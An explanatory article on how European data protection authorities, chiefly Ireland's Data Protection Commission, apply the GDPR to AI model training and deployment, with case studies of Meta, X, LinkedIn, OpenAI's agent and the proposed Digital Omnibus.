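# Data protection authorities as regulators of frontier AI models

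## What is a lead data protection authority?

A data protection authority is the independent public body in each European country that enforces the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018. The law's term is "supervisory authority". When a company handles data about people in several countries, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its European base, and it takes charge of the case on behalf of all the authorities. For many large technology companies, including some that build AI models, the lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because those companies run their European business from Ireland.

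The GDPR's articles do not mention artificial intelligence, but the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* describes a year spent using the GDPR to regulate how large firms train generative AI models. The GDPR's powers arguably made privacy regulators the default enforcers of AI conduct in Europe. When chatbots reached the public, these regulators could already demand documents, order changes and halt a product, while no European body dedicated to AI could do so. If so, an Irish privacy office of 295 people has held much of Europe's practical control over frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time).

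### The basic terms

Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable living person. It includes names, location trails, online identifiers and sets of details that could together identify someone. Processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with this data, including collecting, storing, consulting, altering, disclosing and erasing it. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. It carries the main legal duties and must be able to prove that it meets them.

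A controller needs a legal basis for processing personal data, and Article 6 of the GDPR allows only six. They include consent, necessity for a contract with the person concerned, and legitimate interests. The legitimate interests basis lets a company process data for its own purposes without asking, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned outweigh the company's interests. AI developers usually claim this basis for training.

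Processing is cross-border if a company processes the data through establishments in more than one EU country, or if it has a single establishment but the processing substantially affects people in several countries. *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?* (Brito Bastos and Pałka, 2023) gives two examples. Only the Romanian authority is responsible for a Romanian pizzeria whose customers are all in Romania. If a Swedish company streams to subscribers in several countries, its processing is cross-border and the Swedish authority takes the lead.

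### How a case finds its lead authority

The Swedish example is easy because the company has one base. When a company has several, Article 56 gives the lead to the authority of the country where it has its main establishment, and makes that authority the company's "sole interlocutor" for its cross-border processing. By default, Article 4(16) defines the main establishment as the place of the company's central administration in the EU. But if a different EU office decides why and how the company processes personal data, and has the power to get those decisions carried out, that office is the main establishment. So if a firm has its European head office in Amsterdam but its Dublin subsidiary decides what happens to user data, the Irish authority would lead.

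Other authorities remain involved in the case. Under Article 4(22), an authority is "concerned" if the company has an establishment on its territory, if the processing substantially affects or is likely to substantially affect people who live there, or if someone has lodged a complaint with it. For a service with users across Europe, practically every authority there qualifies.

A national authority may handle a complaint itself if the complaint relates only to an establishment in its country or substantially affects people only there. It must first tell the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take over the case. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can pursue it.

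The rule exists mainly to spare companies parallel proceedings. *Explaining one-stop-shop* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts it with the 1995 Data Protection Directive, under which each national authority applied its own country's version of the law and a multinational could face separate cases in several states over the same conduct. Today, without a lead authority, it could face 30 cases, one for each country of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The European Commission proposed the arrangement, known as the one-stop-shop, in January 2012 and presented it as a simplification for business. Negotiators later added checks on the lead authority, giving the other authorities a right to object to its draft and providing for arbitration if it will not give way.

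Individuals benefit too. Brito Bastos and Pałka imagine a pizzeria in Hungary that delivers to Austria and later sends advertising to its former customers there. One of them can complain in German to the Austrian authority, while the Hungarian authority gathers the evidence at home, under procedures it knows. They accept the one-stop-shop in such cases but object to it for services used throughout Europe, where a single national office shapes the inquiry and drafts the decision for the residents of every other country. The GDPR applies the same procedure to the pizzeria and to a chatbot offered across the EU.

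### From complaint to decision

Article 60 sets out those steps. A case often begins with a complaint. A person can lodge one where they live, where they work or where the alleged infringement took place, and a non-profit organisation can lodge one on their behalf. If the processing is cross-border, the authority that receives the complaint passes it to the lead. The lead can also open an investigation without a complaint.

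The lead investigates, shares the relevant information with the concerned authorities and writes a draft decision on whether the company broke the law and what should happen to it. The GDPR sets no fixed deadline for this stage and only requires the lead to submit the draft "without delay". For cases that start after 2 April 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) will normally give the lead 15 months to produce a draft, with one possible extension of up to 12 months.

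Once the lead authority circulates its draft decision, the other concerned authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". The objection must concern whether there is an infringement or whether the proposed action complies with the GDPR. It must also clearly show how serious a risk the draft poses to people's fundamental rights or, where applicable, to the free flow of data within the EU. If the lead accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, which the others have two weeks to review. If nobody objects, all the authorities, including the lead, are considered to have agreed to the draft and are bound by it. If the lead rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute.

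Authorities resolved an objection among themselves in a small case against Microsoft, which had suspended a user's account, refused the user a copy of their data and then deleted the data. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission, one authority concerned objected to its draft decision, the two agreed on a revised version, and every authority concerned accepted it. Most cases end without arbitration. Rijo, citing the Board's annual report, counts 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures in 2025, 572 of which led to final decisions, and no binding decisions by the Board on disputes between authorities.

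The lead then adopts the final decision and notifies the company, which must comply in all its EU establishments. But when the authorities agree to reject a complaint, the authority that first received it adopts the decision. This is so that complainants can usually challenge the rejection in a court at home, since anyone suing an authority must do so in that authority's own country.

### The LinkedIn case

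The LinkedIn case went through this whole process without a single objection. In 2018, La Quadrature du Net, a French non-profit, complained to the French authority on behalf of 8,540 LinkedIn users. LinkedIn's EU headquarters is in Dublin, so the French authority referred the complaint to Ireland. The Data Protection Commission (2024) opened its inquiry on 20 August 2018, less than three months after the GDPR began to apply.

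The complaint was about how LinkedIn analysed its members' behaviour to choose which advertisements to show them, using data from the members themselves and from outside partners. LinkedIn claimed different legal bases for different parts of this processing, and the DPC rejected them all. LinkedIn relied on consent for the partners' data, but the DPC found that members' consent was not freely given, sufficiently informed, specific or unambiguous. The DPC also rejected contract as a basis for using the data members had supplied themselves. It rejected legitimate interests because the members' own interests and rights outweighed the company's. It also found that LinkedIn had not properly told members which legal bases it was relying on, and that the processing was unfair.

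It sent its draft to the other authorities in July 2024. None objected, and the commissioners notified LinkedIn of the final decision on 22 October. The decision included a reprimand, an order to bring the processing into line with the law, and three fines totalling €310 million. The investigation and drafting took almost six years, while the steps Article 60 requires after the draft took about three months. The formal stage of consultation among the authorities can therefore hardly explain the delay.

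### Powers and fines

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every national data protection authority powers to investigate, as well as powers to correct violations through measures such as reprimands, orders and fines.

To investigate a company, an authority can order it to hand over any information the authority needs for its tasks. It can also carry out audits, obtain access to all the personal data concerned, and enter the company's premises to access its equipment. To correct a company's practices, the authority can step in before a product launches by warning that planned processing would probably break the law. It can order the company to change its processing in a specified manner and by a specified date, to erase data, or to stop sending data outside the EU. It can also limit processing temporarily or permanently, or ban it outright, which would effectively ban any product that cannot run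 without personal data.

These powers are used routinely, often against much smaller bodies than technology companies. In November 2024 the DPC fined Sligo County Council, in the west of Ireland, €29,500 and banned it from processing personal data through surveillance and number-plate cameras at several sites until it could identify a valid legal basis. In June 2025 inspectors visited the camera sites and control rooms to check whether the council had complied.

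Fines have two ceilings. The limit is €10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the more administrative duties, such as those on security or record-keeping. It is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher, for breaches of the basic principles, the rules on legal basis or people's rights, and for defying an authority's order. In both tiers the percentage gives the higher limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €2 billion. In setting the actual fine, the authority has to weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement, whether it was deliberate, how many people it affected and how far the company cooperated. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, had told investors to expect the Irish case to cost about $425 million, which was more than the eventual fine.

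The DPC also can't collect a fine as soon as it imposes one. It has issued €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, but the Irish state receives the money only after a court confirms the penalty, and an appeal delays that. *Pressing the regulatory pause button pre-trial* (2026), by the law firm ByrneWallace Shields, discusses a case that TikTok brought against the DPC. TikTok's appeal automatically suspended the fines, but the company had to ask the High Court for a stay on the orders to change its conduct. Those orders matter more than the fines to anyone chiefly concerned with what a product does.

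LinkedIn appealed too. It also challenged parts of the Irish statute as unconstitutional and argued that the fine was so severe that it amounted to a criminal-style punishment, according to The Irish Times' *LinkedIn claims data watchdog’s €310m fine is ‘penal’ sanction* (2024). Before hearing arguments about advertising, the High Court had to decide what kind of appeal the law allows. The judge, Cahill (2026), ruled on this on 20 April 2026 in *LinkedIn Ireland Unlimited Company -v- Data Protection Commission*. According to Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*, she agreed with the DPC that the special appeal against fines covers only the fine, so a company must contest the finding of infringement by a separate route. But she also held that a court hearing an appeal against a fine may replace the DPC's decision with its own and may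 admit new evidence and arguments, which leaves the regulator's work far more open to challenge.

Both sides appealed. Colliander (2026) reports in *Linkedins 3,5 miljardersböter prövas direkt i högsta instans* that Ireland's Supreme Court agreed in October to hear both appeals without their first going to the Court of Appeal, partly because the outcome will affect how courts treat other challenges to regulators' decisions. The court refused the DPC's request for priority and will probably hear the case in early 2027. LinkedIn's underlying appeal, over whether it broke the law and what it should pay, has to wait until after that.

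## Why does data protection law apply to AI models?

All of these powers apply only when an organisation is processing personal data. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful results. Developers train language models on text by and about real people, and users then type in much more, so privacy law can apply even though it doesn't obviously cover a set of numbers. The Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is the main official account of how the GDPR applies to this training and use.

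### Where personal data comes in

Much of the personal data comes from the training text. Developers gather a lot of that text by web scraping, which means using software to copy public web pages in bulk. The GDPR has no general exemption for information that is already public. In July 2026 the Board published draft guidance for consultation, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A developer that scrapes personal data needs a legal basis and a defined purpose. It must also tell people that it is using their data, but need not contact them individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. It should collect only what it needs, for example by filtering out certain categories of data, skipping sites that clearly oppose scraping, or using synthetic (artificially generated) data. For accuracy, the Board recommends scraping reliable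 sources and recording the date of the data.

The hardest rule to meet is Article 9, which prohibits processing sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, unless one of a few exceptions applies. In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that this prohibition can cover an entire dataset that contains even one sensitive item. This happens if a company collects the data in bulk, cannot separate the sensitive items at that point and has no exception for them. Any large scrape of the web is bound to contain sensitive items, so on a strict reading the training data of practically every large language model would be unlawful. The Board drew attention to the ruling but did not address the problem in its opinion.

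Companies that run a social network or a chatbot can also train on what their own users write. They have to tell these users directly, because they can easily reach them. They may also have to show that training is compatible with the purpose for which they first collected the data. Someone who posted holiday photographs in 2012, for example, wanted to show them to friends. If a company relies on legitimate interests, users can object on grounds relating to their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it can demonstrate compelling reasons that override theirs.

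Training can leave some personal data in a model's weights. Researchers have extracted such data from some trained models, and users can also come across it by accident. If a model holds personal data, storing, copying or running the model also counts as processing that data. This processing needs its own legal basis, and people may be able to have the data about them erased.

A chatbot's answer about a named person is personal data, whether or not it is true. The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to correction. A company can correct a customer database by editing a record, but a model has no such record, so developers have to filter its outputs or train it further to try to suppress the false statement.

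AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, can process personal data in private accounts. An agent that sorts someone's inbox reads messages from people who have never dealt with the company behind it. The user can agree to this for themselves but not for everyone who writes to them. Whoever is the controller needs a legal basis for handling the correspondents' data and must build safeguards into the design. If the risk to people is likely to be high, the controller must also assess it beforehand. Article 22 of the GDPR adds restrictions when software alone makes a decision with serious effects on someone, such as rejecting a job application.

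### When is a model anonymous?

On 4 September 2024, the DPC asked the Board for an opinion under a procedure that lets any national authority refer a question of general application. The authorities had no common position at the time. The Board adopted its opinion on 17 December. The opinion set out criteria without judging any company's model, and national authorities still have to assess each case on its facts.

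The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so the DPC first asked the Board whether a finished model always counts as anonymous. The Board said it does not, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, and someone may be able to extract it. Models designed to supply personal data, such as a voice model tuned on one person's recordings to imitate them, can never be anonymous.

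Any other model has to meet two conditions. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A model that only a company's employees can use may therefore meet the conditions even if the same model would not if it were public. Developers who publish their weights will probably find the conditions hardest to meet, since anyone can then attack the model directly and a filter on its outputs offers little protection.

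The developer has to supply the evidence. An authority can look at how the developer chose its sources, what it filtered out and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data influences the result. The authority can also ask for attack tests, such as membership inference, in which the tester tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Passing such tests proves resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. If the authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance.

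This standard is very demanding for general-purpose chatbots. Most of them can name a prime minister's birthplace and university because their training text contained those facts. On a plain reading of the standard, a model like that isn't anonymous. A small model trained on carefully filtered data for one task is much more likely to be.

### The test for legitimate interests

A developer that cannot claim its model is anonymous needs a legal basis, usually legitimate interests, for the model as well as for the training data. On 10 November 2026 the Board adopted its final general guidance on this basis, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). The guidelines tell companies neither to treat legitimate interests as a last resort nor to choose them automatically because they seem less restrictive. A company must carry out and document a three-step assessment before it starts processing personal data.

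The first and easiest step of the legitimate interest test is to identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board gave developing a chatbot to assist users as an example of an interest that may qualify.

The company must next show that the processing is necessary, meaning that it would achieve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would work as well. If a model that involves no personal data would achieve the same purpose, the processing isn't necessary. Authorities should pay particular attention to the amount of data. Developers can reply that a capable general language model needs text on the scale of the web. That is a good argument for the dataset as a whole, but it doesn't explain why the dataset had to include a particular source, such as a patients' forum.

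Most disputes will probably be about the final step, weighing the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. Using financial, location or children's data can count heavily against the company, as can collecting data indiscriminately. The Board added that mass scraping may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. Benefits to the people concerned count in the company's favour. Authorities may also consider whether the developer has limited misuse of the model for deepfakes, phishing or disinformation, so the test can extend beyond privacy.

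Much depends on what people could reasonably expect, and a line in a privacy policy is not enough to establish that. The Board also noted that in the Meta case the Court of Justice doubted whether "product improvement" could outweigh the rights of users, especially children, who had no reason to expect such large-scale use of their data.

A company that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add safeguards. It could mask names in the training set, offer an unconditional opt-out, wait before training on collected data so that people have time to object, or respect robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated crawlers should not copy. A safeguard counts only if the GDPR does not already require it, so ordinary data minimisation does not count. Regulators can therefore ask for a range of specific changes short of banning a product.

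### What unlawful training means for the model

If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, an authority can use its usual corrective powers, such as ordering the developer to erase the data concerned. If it is impossible to erase only that data, the authority can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. It may consider the cost, the gravity of the breach and whether retraining would remedy it.

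Without such an order, how the breach affects later use of the model depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, and the same developer deploys it, the authority decides case by case how far the breach affects the deployment. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the breach weakens that claim. If another company deploys the model, that company should have checked how it was trained, including whether the data came from a leak and whether an authority or court had already found an infringement. A ruling against one developer could therefore create problems for every European business that builds on its model.

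If a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, provided that running it involves no personal data. The unlawful training then does not make later use unlawful. The Board stressed that merely asserting anonymity is not enough, and authorities can still act against the training itself. Even so, a developer could conceivably train a model unlawfully, make it anonymous, pay the fine and keep it, unless the authority orders its deletion.

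The GDPR therefore largely does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, but it still applies to the service built around the model, including the personal data that users type into a chatbot and the emails that an agent reads.

### Identifiable to whom?

Opinion 28/2024 considers what the developer "or another person" could find out. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called EDPS v SRB, later ruled on whose viewpoint matters. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks. After the resolution of Banco Popular Español in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with direct identifiers such as names replaced by substitutes.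 Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

The court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people behind them. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as confirming that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. But the SRB still had a duty to inform people, because the court based that duty on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected their comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them later.

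The case concerned the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. An AI developer that buys pseudonymised medical records and cannot trace the patients might now argue that the GDPR does not cover its copy. The hospital that supplied the records would still have to tell its patients about the sale. The ruling helps developers much less with scraped text, where names are usually visible.

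### Why privacy regulators came first

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the GDPR had applied for four and a half years, and data protection authorities already had the staff and fining powers to act. The EU did not adopt the AI Act until June 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

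Data protection authorities acted early on generative AI. *Generative AI and data protection* (2025) records a temporary Italian ban on ChatGPT in 2023, an investigation in Poland, German requests for information and a task force set up by the European Data Protection Board. *How privacy and data protection laws apply to AI*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, counts data protection authorities worldwide among the "first and fastest movers" on AI. In October 2023 the Global Privacy Assembly, their international forum, adopted a resolution stating that existing privacy law applies to generative AI even while countries write new laws for it.

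Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, gave this development its name in her 2023 essay *How Data Protection Authorities are De Facto Regulating Generative AI*. She surveyed investigations around the world and argued that privacy authorities had become the technology's regulators in practice while legislators were still debating AI laws. Her thesis did not address whether privacy authorities should have that role. It also relied mostly on newly opened cases, so it could not show how much the authorities would get companies to change.

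### The Digital Omnibus

The law that gives data protection authorities this role may soon change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that it expected to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as two separate proposals. One postpones parts of the AI Act and became law in July 2026. The other would amend the GDPR and is still some way from adoption.

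The Commission wanted the GDPR's definition of personal data to say that information isn't personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person it relates to, in line with EDPS v SRB. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The changes would also include an exception for sensitive data left over in training sets.

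The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, changed its position on these ideas as it negotiated. Its first draft dropped the new definition, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April 2026 a second draft rejected Article 88c as well, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. This was stricter than the position of the regulators, as the Board and the EDPS had supported the article in February, provided that lawmakers added safeguards. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that the idea had returned in a draft of 21 May. The governments' ambassadors failed to adopt a text on 7 October but agreed on one on 21 October.

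KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the agreement. Under a new Article 88bis, a company could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. It would still have to meet the balancing test that is part of that legal basis. People could object to any AI processing of their data, whatever its legal basis, which goes a little further than the present law. Training sets could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The definition of personal data would stay the same, but under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned.

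The exception for sensitive data may matter more to developers than Article 88bis. The Board already accepts that building a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, but the ruling on mixed datasets leaves developers without an obvious defence.

Supporters say the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", in the words of Thomas Byrne, a minister from Ireland, which held the Council's presidency during the negotiations (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A written rule would also give developers more certainty about a legal basis that critics have long disputed. Some advocates of reform think the Council has done too little. In June 2026, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* complained that much of the reform had moved from the binding text into explanatory passages and guidance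 from the Board.

The Austrian privacy group noyb opposes the Council's text, calling it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and arguing that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful by default. It expects the largest American companies to gain most because they hold the most data. Teachers' unions also objected in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should stay technology-neutral, while Spain wanted companies to still have to justify their use of real data.

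If the balancing test survives, as KIberblick expects, the claim that AI processing would become lawful automatically seems too strong. But noyb reasonably argues that the safeguards add little, because companies that rely on legitimate interests must already let people object. An authority could still find against a developer under Article 88bis, though it might be harder to argue that training on personal data is unlawful in principle.

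*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counts Germany among the supporters. Both may be right in a sense, because Germany had pressed for a looser GDPR throughout, and its reported complaints were about trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Its two lead negotiators strongly disagree. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and says that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out any compromise on data protection. Stroebele Romero reported that in early October the two were working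 through more than 1,500 amendments from their colleagues.

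## What has the Irish regulator made AI companies change?

The DPC has to apply the GDPR as it stands while the EU negotiates over the Digital Omnibus, and with AI companies it has mostly done so informally. Since 2024, Meta, X, LinkedIn and OpenAI have each paused, cut back or altered an AI plan after the DPC raised concerns. The DPC went to court over one of these plans. In the other cases, its staff reviewed the company's proposal, explained their concerns and waited for a better version.

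### Supervision engagement

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) calls this informal work supervision engagement. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC distinguishes it from complaints and formal inquiries. Companies take part voluntarily, before they start processing personal data, so that the DPC can influence a product while its design can still change. The DPC compares the arrangement to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop products under a regulator's supervision.

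Either the company or the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can start an engagement. In 2025, technology multinationals approached the DPC 152 times and the DPC contacted them 200 times, according to its annual report. The company sends its documents, most importantly the data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of the planned processing and how the company will address them. DPC staff question the company and may ask to see the product working. They then send recommendations, and the company replies with changes. For some projects, the DPC also requires a report, months after launch, on whether the safeguards work. A company is probably less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests, because the DPC can also order it to hand over documents or stop processing.

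Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way. The Data Protection Commission (2026) names Airbnb, Apple, DeepSeek, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest, TikTok and X among the companies. The products ranged from language models and agents to facial recognition and age checks, and most of the engagements ended in recommendations. The DPC reports that this work increased significantly over the period, partly because of generative AI. Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan told a conference that by May 2026 AI made up 25% of the DPC's engagement with companies and other controllers, and that generative products made up 79% of that share, or about a fifth of the total (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

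The most common problem is that companies do not tell people enough. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of supervision "decisions" involved transparency, although the DPC calls them recommendations. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate. For instance, criminals who learn that a bank uses AI to detect fraud may find a way round it. The DPC told companies that they must inform people before processing starts and that "no amount of post-processing transparency" makes up for failing to do so. It also objected to notices that are hard to find or attached to features people never open.

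The DPC's engagement with companies has sometimes delayed a launch. DPC commissioner Dale Sunderland said that Google had agreed to postpone and change its Gemini chatbot after consulting the DPC, according to Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*. The DPC has published much more about Meta.

### Meta's training on public posts

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its large language model on public content that adults in Europe had shared on Facebook and Instagram. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model* adds that the plan covered photos, captions and posts, including those on Threads, and that users had until 26 June to opt out. The DPC identified several problems and, with the Hamburg authority's support, asked Meta to pause, which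 Meta agreed to do. On 14 June the DPC welcomed the decision in a three-sentence statement, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), which does not specify the problems.

The pause lasted almost a year. The DPC used the time to obtain the Board's opinion on AI models. Meta then reworked its plan and sent new documents in February 2025. The DPC gathered comments from the other European authorities and made recommendations.

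The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed. Meta notified all users in 2024 and 2025 and gave them longer to react. It made the objection form easier to use, got it working inside the apps and in every European country, and kept it open for more than a year. It told users how to switch all their published posts from public to private, which keeps those posts out of the training data. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's answers, and it revised its assessments of risk and of legitimate interests. Meta set 27 May 2025 as the start date for training and went ahead despite legal proceedings in Germany.

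Meta kept the core of its plan and still trains on people's public posts without asking for consent, so anyone who minds has to object. But the changes to the objection form were worth having, because a right to object is little use to someone whose form doesn't work in their country. Outsiders can check the form and the notices but not the filters, which probably matter more to people who never saw the notice.

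The Data Protection Commission (DPC) relies on Meta to report on how well the safeguards work, and has required it to do so. In May 2025 the DPC expected Meta's report that October. In its own annual report for 2025, the DPC gave no date and wrote only that Meta would submit the report after completing a training run with European data. The DPC had apparently not received it by then.

### The High Court action against X

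X, formerly Twitter, started processing Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, on 7 May 2024, without waiting for the DPC's view. The privacy group noyb put the number of people affected at more than 60 million. In a complaint covered by Fortune (2024), noyb said many of them seemed to have found out from a viral post on 26 July about a new default setting.

The DPC had already been discussing the training with X, which had accepted that it needed extra safeguards. But X introduced them months after the training began, and not for all users at once. In early August the DPC applied to the High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it seek an order suspending, restricting or prohibiting processing when people's rights need urgent protection. According to The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns*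 (2024), the DPC argued that the matter could not wait for the usual procedure because X was processing some users' data without the safeguards.

X denied any wrongdoing. It told the court that it had trained Grok on less than 0.001% of European users' public posts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The DPC answered that "processing" in the GDPR covers much more than activities such as storing data. The judge did not comment on the point, but she accepted that the case was urgent.

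On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. According to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), no lead authority had taken such action before. On 4 September the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced that X had made this undertaking permanent and that the court had struck out the case.

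The case against X took about a month, compared with six years for the inquiry into LinkedIn's advertising. Because X settled, no court ruled on whether it had trained Grok lawfully. The settlement also seems narrower than some later accounts suggest. Pinsent Masons wrote in 2025 that X had deleted the data and promised never again to train Grok on European users' data. The DPC's announcements refer only to the three months of posts, and don't mention deletion or what should happen to any model already trained on those posts. In 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's training on European users' data, so it evidently did not think the undertaking had resolved the issue.

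### LinkedIn's training plan

In March 2025, LinkedIn told the DPC that it planned to start training its own generative models on its European members' personal data in early November. The DPC raised concerns about how LinkedIn would inform members, how much data it would use, whether that data would inadvertently include sensitive data, and how it would handle data about members under 18.

LinkedIn rewrote its notices so that members could see which data it would use and how to opt out. It also reduced the kinds of information it would take and the number of years it would go back. It strengthened the measures that keep under-18s' data out of training, and added filters for pages and groups where members are likely to reveal sensitive information, such as trade union activity.

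Keeping some data out of LinkedIn's AI training went further than the changes the DPC obtained from Meta, at least as the DPC describes them. A model can't reproduce data it was never given, whereas a clearer notice protects only the members who read it and act. The filters also ease the problem of sensitive items in mixed datasets, but they can't solve it completely because members can mention their health or religion anywhere on the site.

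The DPC decided it did not need to intervene further "at present", but it required LinkedIn to report on the safeguards within five months of starting.

### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's case was about a product's behaviour more than its training. In February 2025 the company told the DPC that it planned an EU launch of ChatGPT Agent, which can do tasks such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant table. OpenAI trained it to ask for confirmation before significant actions, including completing a booking or logging in to a private account.

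DPC staff read OpenAI's impact assessment, then asked for a technical demonstration of the system behind the product to see for themselves the guardrails OpenAI had described. For a privacy regulator, this is close to a product safety inspection. The resulting changes were more modest. OpenAI revised the safety and privacy section of a help article, linked to it from the screens that introduce the agent, and added a warning on those screens that users should monitor the agent because it has considerable authority to act for them. OpenAI launched the agent in the EU in July 2025.

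The DPC's account mentions no change to what the agent can do. The guardrails may have satisfied the DPC, or it may not have felt able to ask for different ones. The same pattern appears in a smaller case, in which the online marketplace Etsy planned a customer support chatbot that answers only from Etsy's help material. After the DPC's recommendations, Etsy added a link to a help article on the chatbot's opening screen and stated in its privacy policy how long it keeps transcripts. The DPC counts improvements like these alongside LinkedIn's cut in training data. The Data Protection Commission's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) gives a total of 97 recommendations on AI by June 2025, but that total is a poor guide to how much any product changed.

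### Agents and private messages

By late 2026, AI agents had raised a harder problem than unclear notices. A company that trains a model on the emails its agent reads is using messages from people who emailed its users but never signed up themselves and cannot opt out in its settings.

The issue first arose with Grok Bot, X's agent. In November the DPC asked X to stop training on information that Grok Bot had gathered about other people, and called the practice a serious concern. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which cites Politico. Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* describes the halt as provisional.

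On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that the problem went well beyond X. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several global technology companies had planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extract from private message services. After what the DPC called extensive engagement, the companies gave clear commitments not to do so. Several also promised not to train on sensitive data such as health records. The DPC was still discussing the use of sensitive data and other issues with the companies.

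This was the DPC's firmest position on AI training so far. It had let Meta and LinkedIn go ahead without deciding whether their training was lawful, but it said that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". Under that position, a better notice or an easier opt-out would not make the plan compliant, which makes sense because neither would reach the other person in the conversation.

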